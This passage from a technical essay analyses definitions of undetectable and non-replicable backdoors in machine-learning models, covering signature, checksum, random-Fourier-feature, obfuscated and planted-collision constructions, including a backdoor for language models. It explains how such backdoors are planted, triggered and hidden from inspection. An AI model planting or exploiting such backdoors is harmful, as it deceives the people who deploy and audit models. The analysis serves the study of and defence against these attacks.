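A customer who has finished buying and now wants to help a friend is in this situation. Suppose an outsider can change the loan decision only for the 0.4% of applicants whose income is close to the threshold. A customer who has copied the scrambled password from a purchase can change it for every applicant. The purchase has raised the chance of success from 0.4% to 100%, so the copyable backdoor fails, as it should. With the signature backdoor, the customer still succeeds for only about 0.4% of applicants, so that backdoor passes.

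The constant model is no longer a problem either. The game now supplies x, so a customer cannot use a purchase as x, and any approved x′ would have to contain a forged signature.

For models that return a number, the game should also set the target. The target could be −1 or 1, whichever is further from the model's output for x, which is always at least 1 away. An application that scores 0.37 would get the target −1. With β = 0.1, the attacker would have to lower the score to −0.9 or below, so submitting the application unchanged would no longer win.

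A drawback of these repairs is that the definition would ignore a purchase that helps a customer alter only inputs that almost never occur in the data. This matters little for a bank, since almost nobody submits such applications.

The repaired definition also remains uninformative when outsiders can already fool the model on nearly every real input, because the baseline is then close to 1 again and every backdoor passes. This may happen even with the fixed-key backdoor, where *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* reports that people without the key can efficiently outperform the key holder. A purchase could still save a customer a great deal of work by replacing a long search with a single addition. The definition does not count this saving, because it compares only chances of success and treats any two polynomial running times as equal.

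### What Remark 4.8 gets right

None of the three problems undermines the reasoning behind Remark 4.8. Natural adversarial examples should not disqualify a backdoor, and comparing with the ideal game is a sensible way to discount them. The problems come from which pairs the definition counts as a success.

In the remark's example, Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that if the honest models are robust, a non-replicable backdoor leaves outsiders unable to find any new adversarial example. But under the printed rule, if a backdoor that works on every input passes, outsiders can find a close pair almost every time, as with the plain-text password.

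Once the rule covers both inputs, their conclusion follows for any backdoor that is also white-box undetectable, because undetectability means that the backdoored model is robust if the honest one is. But if attackers may choose both inputs, the honest model in this argument can use practically only one label, because path-halving would show that any other model isn't robust. If the starting point is instead drawn from the data, the same reasoning also covers models that use both labels and are robust around real inputs.

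### An absolute rule about differences

A definition could also avoid the baseline altogether. Suppose Snoogle modifies an honest model h to get h̃. The definition could require that no efficient attacker, even one who has both models and can buy planted examples, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input x′, other than those the attacker bought, for which h̃(x′) ≠ h(x′).

This requirement is absolute, but it doesn't have the problem that Remark 4.8 describes. h and h̃ give the same wrong output on a natural adversarial example of h, so that example doesn't count. The only inputs that count are those affected by Snoogle's modification, and Snoogle can make those as hard to produce as valid signatures.

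Goldwasser and colleagues nearly state this. They claim that no efficient procedure without the key can find an input on which the signature-backdoored model differs from the original, even with the backdoored model's full description. They do not mention purchases in this claim, but the security of the signatures covers them too, since an attacker who has seen many signatures still cannot produce a new one.

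The table applies the four definitions to the two backdoors discussed above, one opened by a scrambled password and one that uses signatures. Its entries are based on the assumption that outsiders can rarely fool the ordinary classifier on a real application.

| Backdoor and honest model | Can customers copy it? | Printed definition | Rule extended to both inputs | Extended rule, x drawn from the data | No new input on which the models differ |
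| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password, constant model | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Signatures, constant model | No | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Password, ordinary loan classifier | Yes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Signatures, ordinary loan classifier | No | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last two columns are correct in every row. The rule about differences would be correct even if outsiders could easily fool the ordinary classifier, because it doesn't use a baseline that would rise in that case.

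Like the ban on triggering inputs, however, this requirement doesn't cover help in finding natural adversarial examples. In an extreme case, Snoogle could deliver the honest model unchanged and sell natural adversarial examples it had found through a long search. The two models would agree on every input, so the requirement would hold trivially, even if each purchase taught customers more about the model's weaknesses. Testing for this kind of help requires comparing success with and without purchases.

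### When there is no original model

The rule about differences can't be applied to some backdoors, because they have no original model to compare with. To plant the fixed-key backdoor, Snoogle runs the honest training algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The backdoored model is the only model this process produces.

A second model that Snoogle trains with honest random numbers would not be a useful standard, because two honest training runs usually give slightly different models. If one model sets the loan threshold at 30,000 and the other at 30,050, they disagree on an income of 30,020, and anyone with both models can find such an income by binary search. Two honestly trained models would therefore violate the requirement.

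Even when an original network exists, the comparison must use the right version of it. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, the honest supplier also scrambles the trained network to protect trade secrets. Scrambling involves rounding, which can change the label of an input close to the boundary between two labels. A fair comparison would therefore use the honestly scrambled network, which contains the same rounding, rather than the network before scrambling.

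*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* also tampers only with random numbers, and replaces the missing original with two fixed thresholds. The key holder can always find two different inputs whose outputs are within δ₀ of each other, while outsiders cannot find two whose outputs are within a larger distance δ₁. But the definition gives outsiders no planted examples, and a single one would reveal the backdoor, because Activate again adds the same secret list of numbers to every input. The paper suggests zero-knowledge proofs for a trainer who wants to use the secret repeatedly to prove ownership.

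Another approach defines success in terms of the planted rule, which decides which inputs trigger the backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether an attacker can plant a rule that a defender cannot reconstruct. The defender receives the model's weights and a sample of inputs, each marked as a trigger or not. The requirement is absolute because every efficient defender must have at most a negligible chance of producing a rule that agrees with the planted one on all but a fixed share of inputs.

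Kaneko proves that no backdoor can meet this requirement if the attacker installs it only through the labels of poisoned training data. A training procedure that installs the rule from labelled examples has, in effect, learned the rule. The defender can therefore run the same procedure on an equally large sample and check which inputs trigger the resulting model. The proof assumes that the defender can get such a sample, which may be hard if triggers are rare.

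Kaneko also points out that someone can reconstruct the rule without being able to produce a planted example. With the signature backdoor, for instance, anyone who reads the weights can find the public verification key and check whether an input is a trigger, but only the holder of the private signing key can make one. A requirement that the rule stay secret would exclude this backdoor, even though its customers cannot make triggers of their own.

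### Do later versions fix the wording?

Goldwasser and colleagues published an extended abstract in the 2022 conference proceedings, which leaves the formal definitions to the full paper. They use absolute wording in its summary, writing that even someone who can request backdoored inputs "cannot backdoor a new input". If backdooring an input means triggering the planted mechanism, this claim is close to the rule about differences, and it is true of the signature backdoor. This property differs from the one in Definition 4.7.

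*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* restates the comparative definition with the same winning condition and the same one-sided rule, which excludes purchased examples only as x′. Its games begin with an honest network that Backdoor then modifies, so an original is available, but the definition of non-replicability still compares only the backdoored model's labels for x and x′. Path-halving therefore still wins the ideal game, and a customer can still win the real game by reversing a purchase.

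*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* also keeps the one-sided rule, and its proof again checks only x′ for a valid signature. However, it describes Activate differently, as producing a nearby input x′ on which the clean and backdoored models disagree. An absolute rule about differences needs this condition, but the paper does not use it to define non-replicability.

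## Which backdoors satisfy the comparative definition?

The signature backdoor satisfies the comparative definition, provided the rule on purchased examples covers both inputs of a pair. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe two backdoors that customers can copy. One is undetectable even to someone who reads every weight, so hiding a backdoor from the bank and protecting it from copying are separate problems.

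### How signatures work

A toy version of the RSA signature scheme keeps only remainders after division by 33. The secret signing key, sk, is the exponent 7, and the public verification key, vk, is the exponent 3. To sign the message 5, the signer computes 5⁷, which leaves a remainder of 14. Anyone can check the signature by computing 14³, which leaves 5 again. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to work out the secret exponent from the public key.

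This toy scheme is insecure at any size, though. An attacker can pick the signature 2 first and cube it to get 8, so 2 is a valid signature for the message 8, made without the signing key. This is a forgery even if the message is meaningless, because the security definition lets the attacker choose any message. Practical schemes prevent it by scrambling the message before signing.

The backdoor needs strong unforgeability, under which a new signature for an already signed message also counts as a forgery. If the verification algorithm ignored the last bit of every signature, a customer could flip that bit in a purchased example and get a new example that still works, without signing a new message.

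### A signature as the trigger

Snoogle trains an ordinary model h and generates a key pair. The backdoored model h̃ splits every input into three parts, (w, y, σ), where σ has n bits, y is a single bit and w is everything else. If σ is a valid signature for (w, y), h̃ outputs the label that y specifies. Otherwise it outputs whatever h would.

To activate the backdoor, Snoogle sets y to the label the customer wants, signs (w, y) with sk, and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits. Copying σ into a friend's application doesn't work, because the friend's w is different and the signature is not valid for it.

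Goldwasser and colleagues use this construction to prove their main theorem (Theorem 5.4), assuming that strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist. The backdoor is black-box undetectable because if an efficient tester without sk found an input where h and h̃ differ, the tester would have forged a signature.

The fraction of an input that changes depends on the input's size and the signature scheme. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. If each coordinate carries one bit, a 512-bit signature changes at most 513 of them, or about 0.34%. In a 32 by 32 photograph, the same signature could change up to 16.7% of the coordinates. Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, has 19,360-bit signatures, which would take up 12.9% of the larger photograph and would not fit in the smaller one.

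The signature also has to cover the rest of the input. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* restates the theorem, but in the version it tests on photographs, the signature covers only a short text and the photograph's correct label. The text, label and signature are all hidden in the photograph. Someone who has bought one altered photograph could therefore copy all three into another and trigger the backdoor there without forging a signature.

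### Why buying examples does not help

To prove that the 2022 construction is non-replicable, one has to find, for every real attacker R, an ideal attacker I who does almost as well without purchases. The ideal attacker gets the full description of h̃, including the verification key vk, and proceeds as follows:

1. I generates a new key pair, sk′ and vk′, and replaces vk with vk′ in the model. Call the result h̃′.
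2. I runs R on h̃′. Whenever R asks for a planted example, I makes one with sk′.
3. When R outputs a pair (x, x′), I submits the same pair.

For R, this game is identical to the real one, because h̃′ consists of an honestly trained h and a fresh verification key, just as h̃ does, and the purchases work. So if R wins the real game with probability 0.30, the pair it outputs here fools h̃′ with probability 0.30.

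But I has to fool h̃, not h̃′. Both models return h's label for any input without a valid signature under either key. So if neither x nor x′ has such a signature, the pair (x, x′) fools both models or neither.

Because signatures are unforgeable, each remaining case has negligible probability. Under the extended rule, neither x nor x′ is a purchase, so a valid signature under vk′ in either input would be a forgery, because the whole input is a message together with its signature. A valid signature under the original key vk would be even harder to forge, since R has seen neither vk nor any signature made with sk. So I wins with probability at least 0.30 minus a negligible amount.

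The reuse step fails if at least one of the two inputs has a valid signature, as when R returns a purchase with its two inputs in reverse order. The swapped model h̃′ approves x because x carries I's signature under sk′, so the pair wins against h̃′. That signature has no effect in h̃, so if h would refuse both applications, h̃ gives them the same label and I loses.

The argument also works in the repaired game, where x comes from the data. I forwards the x it receives to R. A fresh application almost never contains a valid signature, because otherwise one could efficiently forge a signature by collecting applications.

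### A checksum that customers can learn

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce the signature backdoor by first describing a simpler one based on a checksum. The checksum backdoor divides the input's bits into n groups and assigns each group a random secret bit. It activates if every group with secret bit 1 contains an odd number of ones and every group with secret bit 0 contains an even number.

Suppose the secret is 1011 and an input has 12 bits in four groups, 110 101 100 011. The first and last groups contain an even number of ones but should contain an odd number. Changing one bit in each gives 111 101 100 010, which opens the backdoor. Any input needs at most n such changes, plus one to choose the label.

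A given input opens the backdoor by accident with probability 1/2ⁿ, so a bank that only submits inputs has practically no chance of noticing it. But a customer who knows the groups can read the whole secret from one purchased example by counting the ones in each group. A customer who doesn't know the groups can still work out the conditions from roughly as many varied purchased examples as the input has bits, because each condition is a linear equation in those bits.

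Goldwasser and colleagues call this backdoor replicable, but like the plain-text password, it satisfies the comparative definition because an ideal attacker can read the secret in the model's description.

### One secret vector for every input

The other copyable backdoor is the one with a fixed key. It affects a training method called random Fourier features. The method builds a network with one hidden layer, which outputs the label

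sign of Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies each number by the matching coordinate of the input x and adds up the results. The shifts bᵢ are also random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ.

Snoogle trains the network honestly but draws the lists gᵢ from a slightly different distribution. It chooses a secret vector bk, then draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is almost exactly half an odd number, such as 3.5. Adding bk to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine. For instance, if the number in the inner brackets was 0.1, it becomes 3.6, and the cosine changes from 0.81 to −0.81. The weighted sum also changes sign, which flips the label unless the sum was very close to zero.

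This works whatever weights training produced, so a customer who has recovered bk from one purchase can change almost any decision. When outsiders can rarely fool the model on a real application, the purchase greatly increases the customer's chance of fooling it, so the backdoor does not satisfy the repaired definition.

Yet the backdoor is white-box undetectable. To tell Snoogle's lists gᵢ from honestly generated ones, the bank would have to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in high-dimensional space. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two such problems is hard even for quantum computers. If so, the bank could inspect every weight and all the training data without detecting the backdoor.

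The signature backdoor has the opposite strengths, because anyone who reads its description can find the code that checks signatures. So neither property implies the other.

| Backdoor | Can the bank detect it from the weights? | Can customers copy it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checksum | Yes | Yes, after enough purchases |
| Signature | Yes | No |
| Random Fourier features | No | Yes, after one purchase |

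### Can one backdoor have both properties?

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. An obvious approach is to hide the signature backdoor's code with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which rewrites a program without changing what it computes. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions.

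Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that this guarantee was strong enough. It applies only to programs that agree on every input, but a backdoored model and the original disagree on inputs with a valid signature. An obfuscated network would also stand out if the bank expected an ordinary one.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) avoids both obstacles. It avoids the first by using a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. The model stores such a string, and the backdoor activates only if the input contains both a valid signature and a seed that generates the string. The paper avoids the second obstacle by assuming that an honest supplier also obfuscates the network.

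The proof that the bank cannot detect this backdoor compares three obfuscated networks:

1. The honest network has no backdoor.
2. The next network contains the backdoor's code but stores a truly random string. With a 128-bit seed, there are at most 2^128 strings that a seed can generate, out of 2^256 possible strings. The chance that any seed opens the backdoor is therefore at most 2^−128. If none does, this network computes the same function as the honest one, and iO makes the two indistinguishable.
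3. The last network stores a string that Snoogle generated from a known seed, so the backdoor works. Telling it from the previous network would require distinguishing the generator's output from a random string.

A test that distinguishes the honest network from the backdoored one would have to detect one of these two changes. The honest supplier must also pad its network to the size of the backdoored one, because iO's guarantee covers only programs of equal size.

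The result assumes that one-way functions exist and that efficient iO exists for programs of polynomial size. One-way functions provide both the generator and the signatures. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build iO from more established assumptions about which problems are hard. The backdoor is still theoretical, and the 2024 paper leaves open whether something weaker than iO would be enough.

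The paper's argument for non-replicability is less complete. Customers can copy the seed, so the argument relies on their inability to forge signatures. But the comparative definition also requires an ideal attacker who finds natural adversarial examples about as often as a customer does, and the paper does not construct one. The ideal attacker from the 2022 proof cannot be reused directly because it has to replace the verification key, which is now hidden inside an obfuscated program.

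The paper also claims that obfuscation is essential for non-replicability because the signing key would otherwise be visible. But the network in its construction contains only the public verification key. Real-valued inputs cause another small problem because the network reads only a fixed number of binary digits of each coordinate. A customer can change a later digit of a purchased example and get a new input that still opens the backdoor. The new input doesn't help with a friend's application, but it counts as a new example unless the definition treats the two inputs as the same.

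The paper's backdoor for language models is white-box undetectable but isn't designed to be non-replicable. The classifier's backdoor relies on signing the more significant digits of an input and hiding the signature in the less significant ones. Text has no such division, and the paper leaves open even how to define non-replicability for text. The language-model backdoor therefore uses only the seed, which is hidden in the prompt, so anyone who extracts the seed from one prompt can hide it in another.

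The classifier result covers any training method followed by obfuscation, which is not quite what Goldwasser and colleagues asked about. The result does not cover a bank that insists on an ordinary, unobfuscated network. It also cannot extend to every training procedure. If a procedure always returns the same constant model with exactly the same description, the bank can detect any backdoor by comparing descriptions.

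## How much more can the key holder do than everyone else?

Non-replicability compares customers who have bought planted examples with people who have only the model. Neither group has the key, so the definition doesn't measure how much more the key holder can do. Suppose anyone with the loan classifier can get any application approved by changing it as little as Snoogle does. Snoogle's backdoor may still be non-replicable, because buying examples adds nothing to what outsiders can already do, but nobody has a reason to pay for the service.

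Undetectability doesn't measure the key's worth either, because it compares two models, not two attackers.

Goldwasser and colleagues compare the key holder with everyone else only informally. For inputs with n coordinates, they write that a planted adversarial example needs a change of about n^ε for some small ε, while a natural one needs about √n. But concentration of measure shows only that a natural adversarial example exists within about √n, so the nearest one could be closer.

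### Beating the key without having it

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (ICML 2026), Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa report that an efficient outsider can do better than the key holder in the random-features backdoor, where the key holder flips labels by adding a secret vector to the input. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation and do not print a proof.

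A short calculation suggests how an outsider can do this. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of cosines. If an outsider shifts the input by a distance r in a random direction, the expected value of that sum shrinks to about e^(−2π²r²) times what it was. At r = 1 that factor is about three billionths. The remaining random scatter is about as likely to be negative as positive, so about half of attempts flip the label.

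The key holder's vector has length 2·n^(1/(2c)), where c is a whole number that the supplier chooses, so it is always longer than 2. With n = 10,000 and c = 4, the vector changes 10 coordinates and has length 6.3. The outsider needs a random shift that changes all 10,000 coordinates but is less than half as long in Euclidean distance.

An outsider can fool this network on almost any input at the radius the key holder needs. The backdoor would therefore pass even the repaired comparison, because a customer who has extracted the key does little better than one who tries random shifts.

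### Different inputs, nearly the same output

To plant a backdoor whose key is provably worth something, Bogdanov and colleagues turned to the opposite kind of failure. In the adversarial examples discussed so far, a small change to the input has a large effect on the output. An invariance-based adversarial example is a pair of different inputs whose outputs are unusually close. If M(x) is the list of numbers that the model returns for x, the pair (x, x′) is δ-colliding when

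‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length.

Such collisions matter for models that return an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be close to the embeddings of similar inputs. A system might treat two photographs as a match if their embeddings are close enough, so somebody who can produce collisions at will could cause false matches.

Backdoor strength measures how much better the key holder is at this:

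strength = (closest collision an efficient outsider can find) / (worst collision the key holder gets).

The outsider may choose both inputs, while the key holder has to find a partner for any given input. If the outsider's closest pair is 0.01 apart and the key holder's pairs are never more than 0.00001 apart, the strength is 1,000. The backdoor is meaningful only if its strength is above one. For label flips, the ratio compares how large a change each attacker needs. Bogdanov and colleagues put it below one for the random-features backdoor, and the calculation above puts it below one half.

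### What the theorem requires

The theorem covers networks that satisfy three constraints.

- **A random first layer.** It multiplies the input by an m × n matrix A of Gaussian random numbers, with m much smaller than n. This compresses n numbers into m, and training never changes the matrix.
- **Later layers that roughly preserve distances.** If the first layer puts two inputs a distance t apart, their final outputs are between αt and βt apart, where α and β are positive constants. The ratio β/α is called the distortion.
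- **Whole-number inputs from a bounded range,** such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

In such a network, the trainer can arrange to know a secret list z of n entries, each 1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Then, for any x, A(x + z) = Ax + Az is almost the same as Ax, and the later layers keep the two outputs close. By adding z, the key holder can change every pixel by one brightness step while barely changing the output.

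Honestly trained networks also have collisions of this kind. For a random row of A and a fixed list z, the product has absolute value at most κ√n with probability about 0.8κ when κ is small. There are 2ⁿ possible lists, so on average 2ⁿ·(0.8κ)^m of them satisfy this bound for all m rows. That number stays above one until κ falls to about 1.25/2^(n/m). For κ above roughly this level, the trainer's only advantage is knowing where a collision is.

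Knowing it is a large advantage. The theorem puts the strength at no less than about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β/α),

leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. It also bounds the statistical distance between honest and backdoored networks by about √(m/n). This distance is the largest gap between a test's alarm rates on the two kinds of network, even for a test with unlimited computing time.

The bound on outsiders assumes that no efficient algorithm, given a random matrix A, can find a bounded list v of integers, not all zero, for which every entry of Av is smaller than 1/m^ε, where ε is any positive constant. If an outsider found a close enough collision between x₁ and x₂, then x₁ − x₂ would be such a list. Bogdanov and colleagues derive the assumption from the hardness of lattice problems. The abstract of *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* names the problem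 as learning with errors.

### Two million to one

Suppose n = 3,000 and m = 100, and ignore constants, logarithms and the distortion. Then 2^(n/m) is 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, and √(nm) is about 548, so the strength is roughly two million. Outsiders cannot find two different inputs whose first-layer outputs are closer than about 1, while the key holder's pairs are at most 0.0000005 apart. The printed theorem divides both distances by √n, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Changing a single pixel by one step typically moves the first layer's output by about √m = 10, so outsiders can easily find pairs at that distance.

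Distortion can quickly erase this advantage. A common activation function, the leaky ReLU, multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, so each layer may shrink distances by a factor of up to 100. Even if the later matrices cause no distortion, three layers reduce the guaranteed strength from two million to about two, and a fourth reduces it to below one. More compression offsets this loss. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the formula still guarantees a strength above ten million after ten layers.

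The distance bound for the smaller network is about 0.18, which is far from negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe an efficient test that sums the squares of all the entries of A and achieves a gap of order √(m/n). In an honest matrix of this size, the sum averages 300,000, with a standard deviation of about 775. In a backdoored matrix, the average is about 100 lower because each row has almost no component in the direction of z. A tester who sets the threshold halfway between the two averages would flag about 53% of backdoored matrices and 47% of honest ones.

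That is weak evidence about any one network, but Goldwasser and colleagues require the gap to be negligible. The 2026 backdoor therefore does not meet their definition of white-box undetectability. However, its own guarantee also covers tests with unlimited time, so neither guarantee implies the other.

A gap of 0.18 is also too large, by itself, to establish the bound on outsiders, because it would allow an outsider to find collisions in 18% of backdoored networks while almost never finding any in honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues rule this out using a different measure of closeness, the Rényi divergence. They show that a method that succeeds on backdoored networks with probability p succeeds on honest ones with probability at least about p². If p were 1 in 100, the method would work on at least about 1 in 10,000 honest networks, and even that rate would contradict the hardness assumption.

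The theorem applies to fewer networks than its title might suggest. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) criticises the 2022 white-box constructions for covering only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, unlike those of pre-trained models. Bogdanov and colleagues allow many layers, but they also require a random first layer that is unchanged by training.

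### Clothes and collisions

To test the backdoor, Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The first layer compressed each picture's 784 pixels into 256 numbers. A linear classifier using the embeddings labelled about 89% of test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints did not make the network useless.

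A change of one step per pixel is hard to see, so they added a multiple of z to make the change larger. They also made the pictures greyer to keep every pixel within the permitted range, and this lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. In their illustration, the embeddings of an ankle boot and its altered version are much closer than those of two different ankle boots. Depending on the settings, the planted distance can be smaller by orders of magnitude.

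The theorem guarantees nothing at this size. With n = 784 and m = 256, 2^(n/m) is only about 8 and √(nm) is 448, so the formula gives a strength of about 0.02 even before accounting for distortion. The experiment shows that a trainer can produce very close collisions in a working network, but not that the network is statistically close to an honest one, which Bogdanov and colleagues leave to future work.

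They tested outsiders separately, on a single layer with n = 100. Three algorithms searched for a list z with entries −1, 0 or 1 that minimizes ‖Az‖. One picked the shortest column of A, which amounts to changing one pixel by one step. The other two were published search methods, and the table gives the best result of the three.

| Rows of A (m) | ‖Az‖ for the planted list | Smallest ‖Az‖ an outsider found |
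| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

The planted list does better by a factor of about 200 to 400 million, though Bogdanov and colleagues put it at roughly a billion. For m = 10, the theorem's formula gives a strength of only 32. The measured figure is much higher because the planted collisions are far closer than any an honest matrix of this size would likely contain. A tester with unlimited time could therefore expose the backdoor by trying every list. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test can do so, but they have no proof.

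However, a trainer cannot make the collision arbitrarily close, because LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, recovers the planted list if Az is small enough. In tests with n up to 50 and n = 10m/3, LLL failed as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3). These results cover four known algorithms on small matrices, so the claim that outsiders with better algorithms would also fail still depends on the hardness assumption.

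### Counting how different the inputs are

Under the definition of strength, an outsider gets the same credit for finding two inputs that differ by one step in one pixel as for finding two unrelated pictures. Remark 1 of *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* therefore gives a relative version, which divides the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this changes the strength by at most a factor of order B√n, where B is the largest permitted size of an input value.

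The relative version can reduce the guaranteed strength by at most a factor of 255, because the planted inputs are always exactly √n apart and two pictures with pixel values from 0 to 255 are at most 255√n apart. In the example with n = 3,000, the guarantee falls from two million to about 7,700.

Neither version measures how useful the collisions are. A picture and its altered copy may look almost the same, in which case a well-behaved network should give them similar outputs anyway. The key also works only in the direction of z, so its holder can't match two arbitrary pictures. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could plant other or stronger kinds of control.

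A strength above one is enough for a trainer to prove ownership of a network by revealing z. Anyone can then run the network on z and on an input of all zeros, and check that the outputs are almost identical. If the strength were not above one, the proof would not be convincing, because an outsider could produce an equally good pair of inputs.

### Why outsiders can face an outright ban

This definition sets an absolute limit on what an outsider can do. Every efficient algorithm given the full description of the backdoored network must have at most a negligible chance of finding two different inputs whose outputs are within a fixed threshold δ₁ of each other.

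Natural collisions exist here, as the count of lists shows. They don't cause the problem Remark 4.8 describes, because under the hardness assumption no efficient outsider can find one below the threshold. The honest network already has the kind of computational robustness that Garg and colleagues had to build with signatures.

Concentrating on collisions makes this possible. An outsider can find a change of label by path-halving, but no similar method leads to a collision. The first layer maps so many inputs into so small a space that some must collide, but this argument doesn't show which ones.

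The constraints remove the easy ways of finding collisions. If inputs could be any real numbers, an outsider could get an exact collision by solving the m equations Av = 0 for the n unknowns in v and adding v to any input. But v has to be rounded to whole numbers, and with n = 3,000, the rounding errors typically change each of the first layer's outputs by about 16, far more than the threshold of about 1.

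The later layers must preserve distances for a similar reason. If one of them discarded information, an outsider could look for inputs that differ only in the discarded part. This requirement excludes the bank's classifier, which gives all approved applications the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues chose embeddings for their experiment because a classifier's last layer would normally have to compress its input.

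The guarantee also does not cover small changes that flip labels. If a bank put a loan classifier on top of such an embedding, path-halving would still find pairs of close inputs that get different decisions.

### Three comparisons, four backdoors

For four backdoors, the table compares attackers with and without planted examples, backdoored models with honest ones, and the key holder with an outsider.

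| Backdoor | With or without planted examples | Backdoored or honest model | Key holder or outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatures (2022) | Passes if the rule on purchases covers both inputs | Passes only if testers cannot read the weights | Passes if outsiders cannot fool the original model |
| Random Fourier features (2022) | One purchase reveals the key, but the key adds little | Passes even if testers read the weights | Fails |
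| Signatures in an obfuscated network (2024) | Probably passes, but the proof is incomplete | Passes if honest suppliers obfuscate their networks too | Passes if outsiders cannot fool the original model |
| Planted collisions (2026) | Fails, because one purchase reveals the key | The gap is small even for unlimited testers, but not negligible | Passes if the strength is above one |

The signature backdoors pass the last comparison only if the original model isn't fragile. If it is fragile, an outsider doesn't need to trigger the planted mechanism to change a label, because a natural adversarial example works just as well.

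Natural examples matter less for a backdoor that makes a model do something it would otherwise never do. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier such backdoor for transformer language models. No efficient outsider can trigger it, even with access to the weights, but it is not fully white-box undetectable.

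## Should training methods and defences be judged absolutely or by comparison?

Definition 4.7 limits what attackers gain from their purchases. The bank also wants to know whether its model, training method or defence is good enough. It can require either a fixed level of safety or a result close to some reference.

### Close to the best model in a class

The robust loss of a model h is its expected worst loss within the radius:

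R(h) = E[ max of loss(h(x′), y) over all x′ within γ of x ],

where x is an input drawn from the data and y is its correct label. If a wrong label costs 1 and a right one costs 0, R(h) is the robust error used earlier for overlapping classes.

Learning theorists rarely demand a robust loss of zero, because it may be impossible, as it is for the applicants on 29,900 and 30,100, where no model gets below one half. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, therefore compare the learned model with the best model in a chosen class. Given enough examples, the learned model's robust loss must be within ε of the best model's with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever distribution the data come from. If the best model has a robust loss of 0.20 and ε is 0.01, the learned model's robust loss must be at most 0.21. They also treat the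 case where some model in the class has a robust loss of zero. The limit is then ε itself, which is an absolute requirement.

Without an attacker, whether a class is learnable depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. Income thresholds have VC dimension 1. For any single income, one threshold approves it and another refuses it, but no threshold approves the lower of two incomes and refuses the higher. If the VC dimension is finite, a learner can learn the class by picking the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data.

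When an attacker can alter inputs, picking a model from the class can fail even at VC dimension 1. Montasser and colleagues show this for a learner with m training examples, using 3m inputs that are far apart. Every model in their class labels all of these inputs correctly but mislabels a point near each of m of them. No two models mislabel the same point. The data use only 2m of the inputs, so a model whose mislabelled points are all near the other m is perfectly robust. But the learner has seen at most m inputs and can't tell which of the rest are in use. Whichever model it picks, an attacker can fool that model on at least a quarter of the data, averaged over the possible choices of the 2m inputs.

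A learner that may output a model outside the class can take the majority vote of three models from the class. Since no two of them share a weak spot, at least two are right at every point near the data, so the majority vote is right there too. Montasser and colleagues prove that voting can achieve robust learning for every class of finite VC dimension and every set of permitted changes. Their learner trains many models on small parts of the data and combines them by vote.

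The proof is far from a practical method. The number of examples it requires grows with the product of the VC dimension and the dual VC dimension, and the dual can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension itself. The learner also has to train on the order of m^d models, where m is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension. With 1,000 examples and d = 10, that is 10^30 models. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) restates the result and still describes the number of examples as sometimes exponential in the VC dimension.

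The strength of this standard depends on the class. Suppose a class contains only "always approve" and "always refuse", and half of all applicants deserve approval. Both models have a robust loss of 0.5, so a learner that returns either one passes.

### Certifying a model from an untrusted supplier

Suppose the bank wants a certifier, an efficient test that accepts Snoogle's model only if it is robust. Goldwasser and colleagues identified an obstacle in 2022. Suppose a training method produces models that have no adversarial examples, or at least none near real inputs. If Snoogle can plant an undetectable backdoor for this method, it can deliver a model in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can tell this model from a robust one.

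A certifier that accepted 99% of honest models and 1% of backdoored ones would detect the backdoor, which contradicts undetectability. Any certifier's acceptance rates for honest and backdoored models can therefore differ only negligibly. If it rejects every fragile model, including the backdoored ones, it must also reject almost every honest model the method produces.

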